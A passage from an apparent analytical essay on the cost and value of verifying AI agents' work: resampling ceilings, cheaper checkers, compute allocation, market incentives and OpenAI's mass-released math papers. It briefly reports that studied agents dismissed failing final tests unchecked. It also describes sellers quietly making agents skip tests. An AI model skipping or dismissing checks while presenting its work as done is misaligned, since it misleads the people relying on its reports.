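Extra attempts also have limited value because they produce more programs that pass the tests without raising the share of those programs that are right. Suppose an agent's program is right 30% of the time, and a test suite passes 90% of right programs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 27 right programs and seven wrong ones pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 270 right programs and 70 wrong ones pass. In both cases, 79% of the programs that pass are right.

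Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that pass, and w the share of wrong attempts that pass. Any one attempt passes with probability s = at + (1 − a)w. If the harness makes N attempts and submits a random one of those that pass, the chance of submitting a right one is

(at / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

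The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The example works out as follows.

| Attempts | At least one is right | Harness submits a right program | Harness submits a wrong program | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 21% | 0% |

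With one attempt, the test suite lowers the success rate from 30% to 27%, because it sometimes rejects a correct program and there is no other to submit. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, where using a language model to judge and filter a single code fix cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%. Filtering may still be worthwhile if a wrong fix does more damage than no fix, since the success rate counts both simply as failures.

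In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic test suite, then used a much larger suite to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned 1 point, an incorrect one lost a set number of points, and giving up scored zero. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free.

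The reason is that the agent solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. If only 2% of attempts at a hard task are right, about five in six of the programs that pass the example's test suite are wrong. More attempts then mainly increase the chance of submitting a wrong program.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that a larger share of passing programs was wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them. At those pass rates, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and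 a weak one 10%, and all correct programs pass, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

Asking more judges doesn't always catch more wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a language model picked at random from a group of eight accepted 51% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and 93% of right ones. A majority vote of nine such judgments accepted 53% and 96%. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight models, so asking again mostly repeated the error.

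On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine judgments instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. It raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Extra judgments raise the maximum success rate on a task only if they increase the acceptance rate of right answers relative to that of wrong ones. The answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

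In a few fields, a checker accepts no wrong work, so w is zero and the ceiling disappears. The clearest case is a proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formal proof. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most tasks have no such checker, and that a finite test suite can pass a wrong answer.

One Terminal-Bench task shows how that happens. It asks for a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue (the one with the largest absolute value) and the matching eigenvector. A submitted program passed every test but failed on some matrices whose entries differed enormously in magnitude. The benchmark tests correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test doesn't check the results. The checker built by Sun and colleagues tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes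 a similar case, in which a newly generated input revealed an error in a program that had passed a benchmark's whole test suite.

Improving the tests can therefore be a better use of money than making more attempts. In the example with a 30% success rate, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the chance of submitting a correct program by about one percentage point. Keeping 10 attempts but improving the test suite so that it passes 5% of wrong programs instead of 10% raises that chance from 78% to 86%.

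## Making checks cheaper and choosing when to run them

Developers can often get more from a fixed checking budget by discarding weak attempts before an expensive check, checking risky answers more thoroughly than safe ones, or using a cheaper checker.

### Discarding attempts before the expensive check

When an agent makes many attempts at a task, choosing among them can take more tokens than making them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied a workflow that some open coding agents use to choose among 16 attempts at a software issue. A language model reads the full record of every attempt and scores it. The harness keeps the eight attempts with the highest scores, filters them with the project's existing tests and then with new model-written tests, and submits the highest-scoring attempt that remains. With the agent DeepSWE-Preview, making the attempts took about 850,000 tokens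 per issue and choosing took 1,035,000.

LatentSift replaces the first reading with a filter that uses no tokens. It works on hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

1. Before deployment, the developer stores hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at training tasks.
2. For each step of a new attempt, the filter finds the nearest stored state from a success and the nearest from a failure, and subtracts the first distance from the second. A positive result means that the step looks more like a success.
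3. The filter does this separately for the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tool results. It averages over the steps, giving later ones more weight, and ranks the attempts on each of the three measures. An attempt keeps only its worst rank.
4. The filter averages that rank with one from a small trained scorer and keeps the top eight attempts.

The tests then run as before, and the language model reads only the attempts that pass, about four per issue. For the agent R2EGym-32B, the tokens per issue break down as follows.

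| Workflow | Reading attempts | Writing tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 × 22,900 = 366,000 | 233,000 | 600,000 |
| With LatentSift | about 4 × 18,900 = 76,000 | 229,000 | 305,000 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from reading four attempts instead of 16. The share of issues solved hardly changed.

| Agent | Tokens for choosing, before and after | Issues solved, before and after |
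|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 1,035,000 to 392,000 | 59.3% to 60.1% |
| R2EGym-32B | 600,000 to 305,000 | 46.6% to 47.7% |
| R2EGym-14B | 575,000 to 291,000 | 43.3% to 43.0% |
| CWM | 930,000 to 467,000 | 54.2% to 54.2% |

Using a better model to read the attempts can still be worth more than the tokens LatentSift saves. When Han and colleagues used a different model as the reader in the original R2EGym-32B workflow, the workflow solved 49.7% of issues, two percentage points more than with LatentSift. The additional 295,000 tokens would cost only about $2.36 even at Fable 5.2's input price, so the more accurate workflow is the better choice if an unsolved issue costs more than about $120. Han and colleagues didn't try that reader at the end of the LatentSift workflow, which might have combined the higher accuracy with the token savings.

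Filtering is also fairly easy here, because only one correct attempt among eight has to be kept. On DeepSWE-Preview issues with at least one correct attempt, LatentSift kept one 97.7% of the time, while discarding half of the attempts at random did so 93.2% of the time. Keeping the attempts with the fewest steps solved 47.6% of issues on R2EGym-32B, almost the same as LatentSift, but did 1.7 points worse on DeepSWE-Preview. Much of the benefit therefore comes from running the tests before the compute-intensive reading. The step-count filter is useful to developers who rent a closed model, since they can count its steps but can't see its hidden states.

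*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies how many answers to generate and how many of the top-ranked ones to send to a costly checker. It finds that no single setting suits every prompt.

### Matching the depth of a check to the risk

A system with only one answer to check can still choose how thoroughly to check it. SEVRA decided only whether to review an answer. *BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) gave its system three options for questions about company financial reports.

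| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| None | returns the first answer |
| Light | looks for obvious errors, such as a wrongly copied figure, and otherwise keeps the answer |
| Deep | solves the question again without seeing the first answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator program and compares the results |

To train the part that chooses, called the router, they ran all three levels on questions with known answers. They labeled each question with the level that gave the highest value of

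(1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − λC,

where C is the token cost and λ sets how much accuracy a token must buy. A small classifier then learned to predict the label from information available before any check. Warning signs include a percentage question whose answer isn't a percentage, and a formula with no numbers listed for it. If the first answer is right, or if neither check can repair it, the label is "none". The router therefore learns to skip hopeless answers as well as safe ones.

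Jenq and Shen tested the router on six models, from Qwen-3.5-4B to GPT-5.4, against three fixed policies: never check, always check lightly and always check deeply. The router was more accurate than never checking and generally beat always checking lightly. It approached the accuracy of always checking deeply with fewer tokens, and sometimes exceeded it, possibly because deep checks changed some answers that were already right. They tried 26 values of λ, each with its own balance of token use and accuracy, and report the savings as curves rather than a single percentage. The curves show the routers that did best on the test questions, so a developer who has to choose one in advance may get slightly worse results. The developer also needs a large set of questions with known answers to train the router. Jenq and Shen used 6,251.

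*Anytime Verified Agents* (Patel, 2026) describes a system that divides a user's budget among searching for a solution, sampling more answers and checking them, and adjusts the split as it works. It estimates how uncertain the current answer is and how much reliability each further step would add, and it can stop a series of checks early. Patel tested it with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on math problems, short programs and questions that combine facts from several documents. At the same level of reliability, it cost less than searching to a fixed depth, voting or always checking, with comparable accuracy. The savings depend on the uncertainty estimate, because a wrong answer that looks certain would receive little checking.

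### Why harder tasks shouldn't always get more

It seems natural to spend the most on the hardest tasks. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows why this often fails when the budget is small. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that attempt number k + 1 is the first to succeed is

p(1 − p)ᵏ.

Another attempt adds little on an easy problem, which an earlier attempt has probably solved already, or on a very hard one, which the next attempt will probably not solve either. If attempts are independent, the fourth raises the overall chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points when each attempt has a 90% chance of success, 10.5 points when each has a 25% chance, and 1 point when each has a 1% chance.

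Suppose an agent has two problems, with success rates of 20% and 1% per attempt. The table shows how many of the two it can expect to solve.

| How the agent divides its attempts | 10 attempts in total | 200 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| 20% to the easier problem, 80% to the harder | 0.44 | 1.80 |
| All to the easier problem | 0.89 | 1.00 |

With 10 attempts, the agent does best to give up on the harder problem, but with 200 it has plenty for the easier one and should use most of them on the harder one.

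Bae tested this on stored answers to math and programming problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. He measured how much each rule gained over equal division, as a share of the largest possible gain. The best published rule that favors hard problems is designed to give each problem enough attempts to reach a target chance of success. It captured at least half of the possible gain on sets of problems that the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard sets, even though Bae supplied the true success rates. The rule worked when the average number of attempts times the average success rate was 4 or more, and failed when it was 1.5 or less. In at least 13 of the 221 papers he surveyed, the hardest problems get the most attempts, but many of the tests in those papers used budgets large enough for that to work well.

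Rules that consider expected gain can avoid the problem. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to allocate one answer to easy questions, more answers and a vote to questions where voting helps, and little compute to hopeless ones. They report a relative accuracy gain of up to 12.8% on math problems, from 49.1% to 55.4% with Qwen2.5-7B. But the 49.1% baseline used two answers for every question, so a correct answer couldn't outvote a wrong one. A fairer baseline, which randomly divided an average of about three answers per question, reached 51.5%. The classifier still did 3.9 points better and used fewer answers.

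If a checker can confirm success, the agent can stop working on solved problems and cycle through the rest. Bae found that no other strategy beat cycling unless the agent had some information about which problems it could solve. Records of a related model's past attempts at the same problems raised the share solved by the small model Pythia-1.4B from 14% to 27%. Difficulty ratings by Gemini and Claude, based only on the problems' text, added at most 1.7 percentage points for the two Pythia models. A company has such records when it reruns the same tests on each new version of its software, but usually not for a new customer request.

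The gain also requires a strict checker. The gain almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers, because the agent stops working on a problem once the checker accepts an answer. Over 16 attempts, that checker would accept a wrong answer on 56% of the problems the agent can't solve. Rejecting 20% of right answers did little harm, because the agent could try again.

Bae studied attempts rather than checks, and his models were mostly small and old. But the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile is similar, since a check also gains little when the work is almost certainly right or the model couldn't repair it. Jenq and Shen found questions of both kinds with all six of their models.

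### Using a cheaper checker

A checker normally writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes a lot of compute. In discriminative verification, a small model reads an answer and returns only a score. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to judge solutions written by a model with 32 billion. They trained it on right and wrong solutions to the same problem so that it learned to score the right ones higher.

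On AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the computation needed to write them. Having a larger model write out one check of each solution added about 155%. The scorer was not accurate enough to use alone.

| How the system chooses among 32 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Solution with the highest score | 60.8% |
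| Scores combined with the vote | 69.1% |

Among many solutions, the scorer will probably give at least one wrong answer a very high score. The combined method guards against this by grouping solutions with the same answer and rating each group as

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the total number of solutions and n is the number in the group. With 32 solutions, a lone answer that scores 0.9 gets a rating of 0.03. An answer shared by ten solutions with an average score of 0.6 gets 0.44 and wins.

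The combined method beat the vote by 0.8 to 2.5 points on four benchmarks. It also beat written-out checks at small computation budgets, because it left almost all the computation for writing solutions. Written checks did better at larger budgets, since writing more solutions eventually stops helping. With two written checks per solution, they overtook the combined method at roughly the computation needed to write 35 solutions, but with only one, they still did worse even at 128 solutions.

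A developer can also use an ordinary but smaller model as the checker. In *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises sending planning and verification to smaller, faster models and reserving the largest model for the work itself. It also advises scoring each first answer cheaply, running a full review only when the score is low, and switching reviews off for kinds of task where they never help. AWS gives no measurements of how much these steps save or how many errors they let through.

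Reviewing only a 10,000-token change, as in the earlier example, costs $0.12 on Fable 5.2 and about $0.03 on GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model. Suppose one change in ten is wrong, and Fable would repair half of those errors while Sol would repair 40%. Using Sol would then save about $9 per hundred changes but leave one more error, so it is the better choice only if an error costs less than about $9. Errors in most professional work can cost far more than that, so a slightly weaker checker can lose much more money than it saves.

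Iyengar found that a strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, so a small checker is likely to have the most trouble with them. Bae's tests of scoring models show that a checker may detect little on hard problems. He chose problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 30% of the time and set each scorer's threshold to accept about 1% or 5% of wrong answers.

| Scorer and problems | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
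|---|---|---|
| Qwen's scorer, hard MATH500 problems | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen's scorer, hard MATH500 problems | 5% | 54% |
| ArmorRM, hard GPQA problems | 1% | 3% |
| ArmorRM, hard GPQA problems | 5% | 5% |

At the looser setting, ArmorRM accepted right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval gave no evidence that an answer was right. Montgomery and colleagues gained 2.1 points over voting on GPQA, but they used a different scorer, a stronger solver and questions of every difficulty. A scorer can help on average and still miss errors on the hardest questions, so developers need to test a checker that uses little compute separately on hard cases.

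### Whether falling prices will remove the limit

The price of all these checks is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on the GPQA Diamond science questions, which cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026.

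If the price of the earlier test run fell 13-fold, from $0.076 to about $0.006, the tests would be worth running whenever an error cost more than $0.14, compared with $1.85 now. Many checks that are too expensive today would become worthwhile within a year or two.

However, Roodman measured math, science and games of skill, and the rate of decline varies with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold fall per year for one set of math problems and a 3.2-fold fall for a harder set. The decline also applies to a fixed level of performance, so users get the full saving only if they keep doing the same work to the same standard. Those who move to the strongest model may pay more. A token on Fable 5.2 costs 60% more than one on Opus 4.8.

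Longer tasks can also cancel out the savings from lower token prices. In the earlier formula, the number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of rounds, so a task with 3.6 times as many rounds processes about 13 times as many tokens. If the price per token also fell 13-fold, the session would cost about the same as before. A final test run would still be cheaper than today, but the saving would be less than 13-fold because the agent would have to reread a longer context.

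Some of the fall in price may come from less checking. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* attributes the fall partly to better hardware, small models that learn from large ones, and training models to reason more concisely. If the shorter reasoning leaves out useful self-checks along with the padding, the cheaper answers are also checked less carefully. A benchmark score would reveal this only if the missing checks mattered on that benchmark.

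Cheaper tokens don't reduce the other costs of a check. In the earlier example of a 50-second review, the output costs $0.16 and the engineer's waiting time costs $1.25, so a 13-fold fall in the token price would cut the total only from $1.41 to $1.26. The biggest change would be for thorough reviews that run in the background. If a $20 code review fell to about $1.54 and worked as well as the test run in the example, it would be worth running when an error cost more than about $38, instead of nearly $490.

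## Whether the market pays for too little checking

Even if the price of a $20 review falls to $1.54, whoever decides whether to run it usually compares that price with their own potential losses from a mistake and leaves out everyone else's. They may also be unable to tell a careful agent from a careless one. Critics of the market argue that competition therefore systematically produces too little checking.

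### What counts as too little

Checking is underfunded if one more check would cost less than the losses it would prevent for everyone affected, including the buyer, the seller and people outside the contract, such as a customer whose data leaks. In the earlier rule for when a check pays, L then covers all their losses. The cost c covers the resources a check uses, not its price, because the price includes the seller's profit, which the buyer loses but the seller gains.

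Suppose an error costs the buyer $3 and other people $20. The agent can run a series of independent checks, each costing $0.076 and as good as the test run in the earlier example.

| Check | Net share of work turned from wrong to right | Worth to the buyer | Worth to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | $0.12 | $0.94 |
| Second | 2.0% | $0.06 | $0.46 |
| Third | 1.0% | $0.03 | $0.23 |
| Fourth | 0.5% | $0.01 | $0.11 |
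| Fifth | 0.2% | $0.01 | $0.05 |

A buyer who pays $0.076 per check stops after the first. For society as a whole, only the first four checks are worth more than they cost. The buyer therefore skips three worthwhile checks, a net loss of about $0.57 per task.

Showing that the market pays for too little checking requires evidence that prices, contracts or competition led someone to leave out a check that was worth running. A low count of checks isn't enough, because additional checks may not be useful. Claude Opus 5 ran more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol on issues that both models always solved, so the extra tests may have been worth nothing. Some useful checks are also missing for reasons that aren't commercial. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied usually dismissed a failing last test without a quick comparison with the starting code. That is too little checking by almost any standard,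 but price can hardly explain it.

### Why buyers may not get the checks they would pay for

Buyers can look up the price and speed of an agent's tokens, but not how often the agent skips a test. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the general problem using the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and stop selling, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who can't change the quality of their cars, a company that sells a careful agent can later make it check less.

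With a flat subscription, the seller saves $0.038 whenever the agent skips the test run, which was worth $2.05 to the buyer in the earlier example. If the buyer can't tell whether the agent ran the tests, the seller's revenue stays the same and skipping is profitable, although buyer and seller together lose about $2.01.

Buyers could learn from experience, but slowly. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time and another, which runs the tests, is wrong 5.9% of the time. A buyer would need about 680 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For some work, experience doesn't help. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) used the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer can't cheaply judge even after using the product, such as whether a repair was necessary. Similarly, a clinic may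 not notice for years that a summary of medical notes left out an allergy.

Sellers can also find it hard to observe quality. Anthropic, which has far more data than most customers, lowered the default effort in Claude Code in March 2026. It then had trouble distinguishing early complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems users reported.

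An error that appears late also does less damage to the seller's reputation. If customers trace only one error in ten to the agent, the $0.038 test run is worthwhile for the seller only if each traced error costs it at least about $9.30 in future profit, compared with $0.93 if customers traced every error.

Other errors harm people other than the buyer. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real coding sessions, in which code written by agents had more security vulnerabilities than code written by people. When someone exploits a vulnerability, much of the damage may fall on the software's users, who had no say in the agent's effort level. Buyers therefore have too little reason to look for these flaws, though the comparison doesn't show that more checking by the agents would have closed the gap.

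Competition can make this worse. A seller that adds the test run has to absorb the cost or raise its price, and its agent answers more slowly. Buyers notice the price and the delay immediately. Unless the seller can prove that its agent makes fewer mistakes, it may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests.

### Human checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) develops this into a theory of the whole economy. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. More computation and accumulated knowledge steadily lower the cost of automation, but the cost of verification falls much less because people have to do the verifying and their time is limited. The paper divides work into four zones according to these two costs.

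| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Early uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, fell into the safe zone because a person could judge the output in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, more work moves into the risk zone. Catalini and colleagues argue that deploying unverified work there becomes "privately rational" for a company, because the company keeps the gains and shares the risk with everyone else. They call this risk to others a "Trojan Horse" externality.

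The scarce input in Catalini and colleagues' theory is human attention, so the theory doesn't apply directly to the checks an agent runs on its own work. Those checks use computation, which gets cheaper every year. Catalini and colleagues expect this to help little, because an AI system that verifies another may have the same blind spots and create false confidence. Iyengar's finding that many wrong answers fool most models supports this objection. But the objection is much weaker for a test run or a calculation, which doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

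Buyers also have a selfish reason to want more checking by agents, because human attention is expensive. Bhati reports that an engineer at Google spends about 60 minutes of active work on a code change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $90 an hour, the $0.076 test run costs as much as three seconds of that engineer's time. Test runs that save the engineer more than three seconds on average benefit the company even if they never prevent an error from reaching a user.

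Figures on software releases suggest that companies don't ship everything agents write. Bhati reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180% but releases by only 30%. Developers therefore made about 2.2 times as many commits per release as before. Smaller commits or abandoned projects may explain part of the gap, but review and testing probably hold back some of the work too. But Bhati also cites a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals that associated greater use of AI with less stable software delivery. Neither study separates the agents' own checks from other checking.

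### Why the gap may be small

Other people's losses often make no difference to the decision. A buyer who would lose $50 from an error will run the $0.076 test for their own sake. If b is the net share of work that a check turns from wrong to right, a well-informed buyer who pays what the check really costs leaves out a worthwhile one only when

b × (the buyer's loss) < c < b × (everyone's loss).

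The test run would be underfunded only if the buyer's own loss were below $1.85 and the total loss were above it. For a $20 review with the same success rates, the threshold is nearly $490. By this reasoning, underfunding should be rare for cheap tests in professional work and more common for expensive reviews, such as security audits, where outsiders would bear most of the harm.

This argument assumes that buyers are informed and decide task by task. But most users keep the default effort level, and an administrator may set a token budget without knowing what an error costs the team that uses the agent. Such buyers can skip an eight-cent test on a task with $1,000 at stake.

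Customers can push a company to correct a bad default, but only if they notice the errors it causes. After complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and set a higher one, xhigh, for Opus 4.7. It also promised broader evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might trade away intelligence. Still, the lower default lasted 34 days, and the people who complained were developers who could read the code the agent wrote. A customer who never learns that a support agent gave them the wrong refund rule can't complain about it.

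Buyers also pay for checking as a separate product, such as code review. Some platforms add checks by default. Bhati reports that GitHub now automatically scans changes by other companies' coding agents for security flaws, vulnerable dependencies and exposed passwords or keys. GitHub says that similar scans of its own agent's work had already prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities. Critics can reply that these services concentrate on code, where automatic checks are easy to build. Customers also buy reviews mainly to protect themselves, so even a thriving market in reviews can leave outsiders with too little protection.

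Payment per token weakens the critics' case further, because the seller earns more when the agent does more work. But a long unaided review can bring in more revenue than a short test that finds more errors, so a market can pay for too many checks of one kind and too few of another. Some of the missing checks would have lowered accuracy, and leaving those out isn't underfunding, whatever they would have cost. This applies mostly to unaided reviews of work that is already likely to be right, and rarely justifies leaving out a test.

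Spending more on checking can also fail to provide the right check. The Claude Code caching bug of March 2026 got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later reran its review tool on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic had a strong incentive to catch this error and had already paid for many checks, but the reviews had lacked a stronger model and some of the code.

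### The mathematics papers of October 2026

OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers is an example of an AI system producing work much faster than people can check it. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Fifteen days later, the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

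According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, around 45% of the papers had some code for the proof assistant Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% had a complete Lean certificate and that 14 other papers had needed repairs within four days of the release.

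Lean removes the need to check the proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries instead, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In mid-November, many of the papers had still not been systematically compared with their formal statements, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

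Much of the remaining work fell to mathematicians outside OpenAI. If a careful reading takes 40 hours, the roughly 400 papers without Lean code would need about 16,000 hours. Poor writing adds to that time. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call most of the write-ups impenetrable and note that many written proofs differ from their Lean versions. A week before the release, the independent advisory group AGMAI had asked AI companies, in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), to do the literature search and rewriting themselves and to pay for help in understanding the results. It also warned of "substantial negative externalities" when companies use mathematics as marketing. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops, conferences and special programs, but gave no amount.

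The cost of inference probably wasn't the main reason that OpenAI left so many papers unformalized. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Even if formalizing a paper took ten times as much, the 400 papers would cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can verify their own results. Missing definitions may be the harder obstacle. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, whose formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines of new code before anyone can start on a proof.

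Time seems to have mattered more. Xena's impression is that OpenAI went ahead with the release before all the formalizations were complete, and OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them. Delay was also bad for mathematicians, since some of them might have been working on problems the model had already solved. After receiving more than 600 replies to a survey, AGMAI advised companies to release significant results as soon as possible. It wanted proofs formalized as far as possible, but accepted a clear label where that would take too long. OpenAI did warn readers that unformalized results might contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

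Whether this was underfunding depends on how much a wrong paper harms its readers. Suppose formalizing costs $5,000 a paper and 5% of the 400 papers contain a serious error. Formalizing them all would cost $2 million, or $100,000 per wrong paper. At $90 an hour, that is worthwhile if a wrong paper would otherwise waste more than about 1,100 hours of mathematicians' time. A mistake in an obscure paper would rarely waste that much. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) defends the value of the results but knows of no direct practical use for any of them yet, which also limits the harm from an error.

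Some papers justify far more checking than others. The sign error brought down three papers because two of them depended on the first. The release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers also relies on two other new papers from the release. OpenAI formalized at least one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and its formal statement is only nine lines long. A company that formalized papers like these before release and left minor ones for later could be spending about the right amount on checking.

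More formalization isn't always better. Avigad and colleagues argue that a bad formalization of an existing result is worse than none. They cite a sphere-packing project whose members found it easier to discard AI-generated code than to clean it up. Their objection concerns how useful the code is to later mathematicians, so it doesn't apply to a quick Lean check meant only to catch errors.

The case is also an imperfect test of the market. OpenAI gave the papers away, so no buyer chose between a careful and a careless seller, and readers could see which papers lacked Lean code. It does show how a company can shift the work of checking to outsiders even when they know what it has skipped. Criticism then had some effect. On October 26, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts for three further discoveries as "raw research data"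 and said the company had asked outside experts to organize groups to study them. OpenAI had taken advice from AGMAI for the October 6 release, but this time it also recruited experts to lead the work of understanding the new results, though much of that work still fell to outsiders.

### Data that could decide the question

The studies of agents' behavior end too early to show whether the market pays for too little checking. Canedo, Badertdinov and Golubev, and Wang and colleagues counted checks and scored the finished work, but none recorded the losses that wrong results later caused. The studies that Bhati cites on releases and stability follow software further, but they compare levels of AI use rather than levels of checking.

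A company could learn from its own incidents by running a stronger review on each change that caused one, as Anthropic did with the caching bug, and seeing which faults the review finds. It would also have to run the same review on a sample of harmless changes to count the false alarms. If the company makes 10,000 changes a year, reviewing all of them at $20 each would cost $200,000. The reviews would be worth buying if they prevented more than that in losses, after allowing for delay and false alarms.

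Incident records would still miss harm to outsiders. Liability claims capture some of it, but only when a victim notices the damage, traces it to the agent and thinks a claim is worth pursuing. Catalini and colleagues expect a market for insuring the work of AI systems to develop. If insurers gave a discount for agents that run certain checks, the discount would reflect their estimate of the losses those checks prevent, and they would have money at stake in getting that estimate right.

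A randomized trial would give the clearest answer. A provider could assign similar tasks to low or high effort, or to a required final test, and then track reverted changes, reopened tickets and compensation for several months. Measuring the effect on rare, serious losses would take a very large trial. If one task in 1,000 causes such a loss and the extra checks prevent half of them, it would take about 47,000 tasks in each group to detect the difference. Few customers run that many tasks, but the large providers do. Anthropic's 34 days of lower default effort and GitHub's two billing systems for Copilot could also provide comparisons, if the companies linked their usage records to what later happened to the code.
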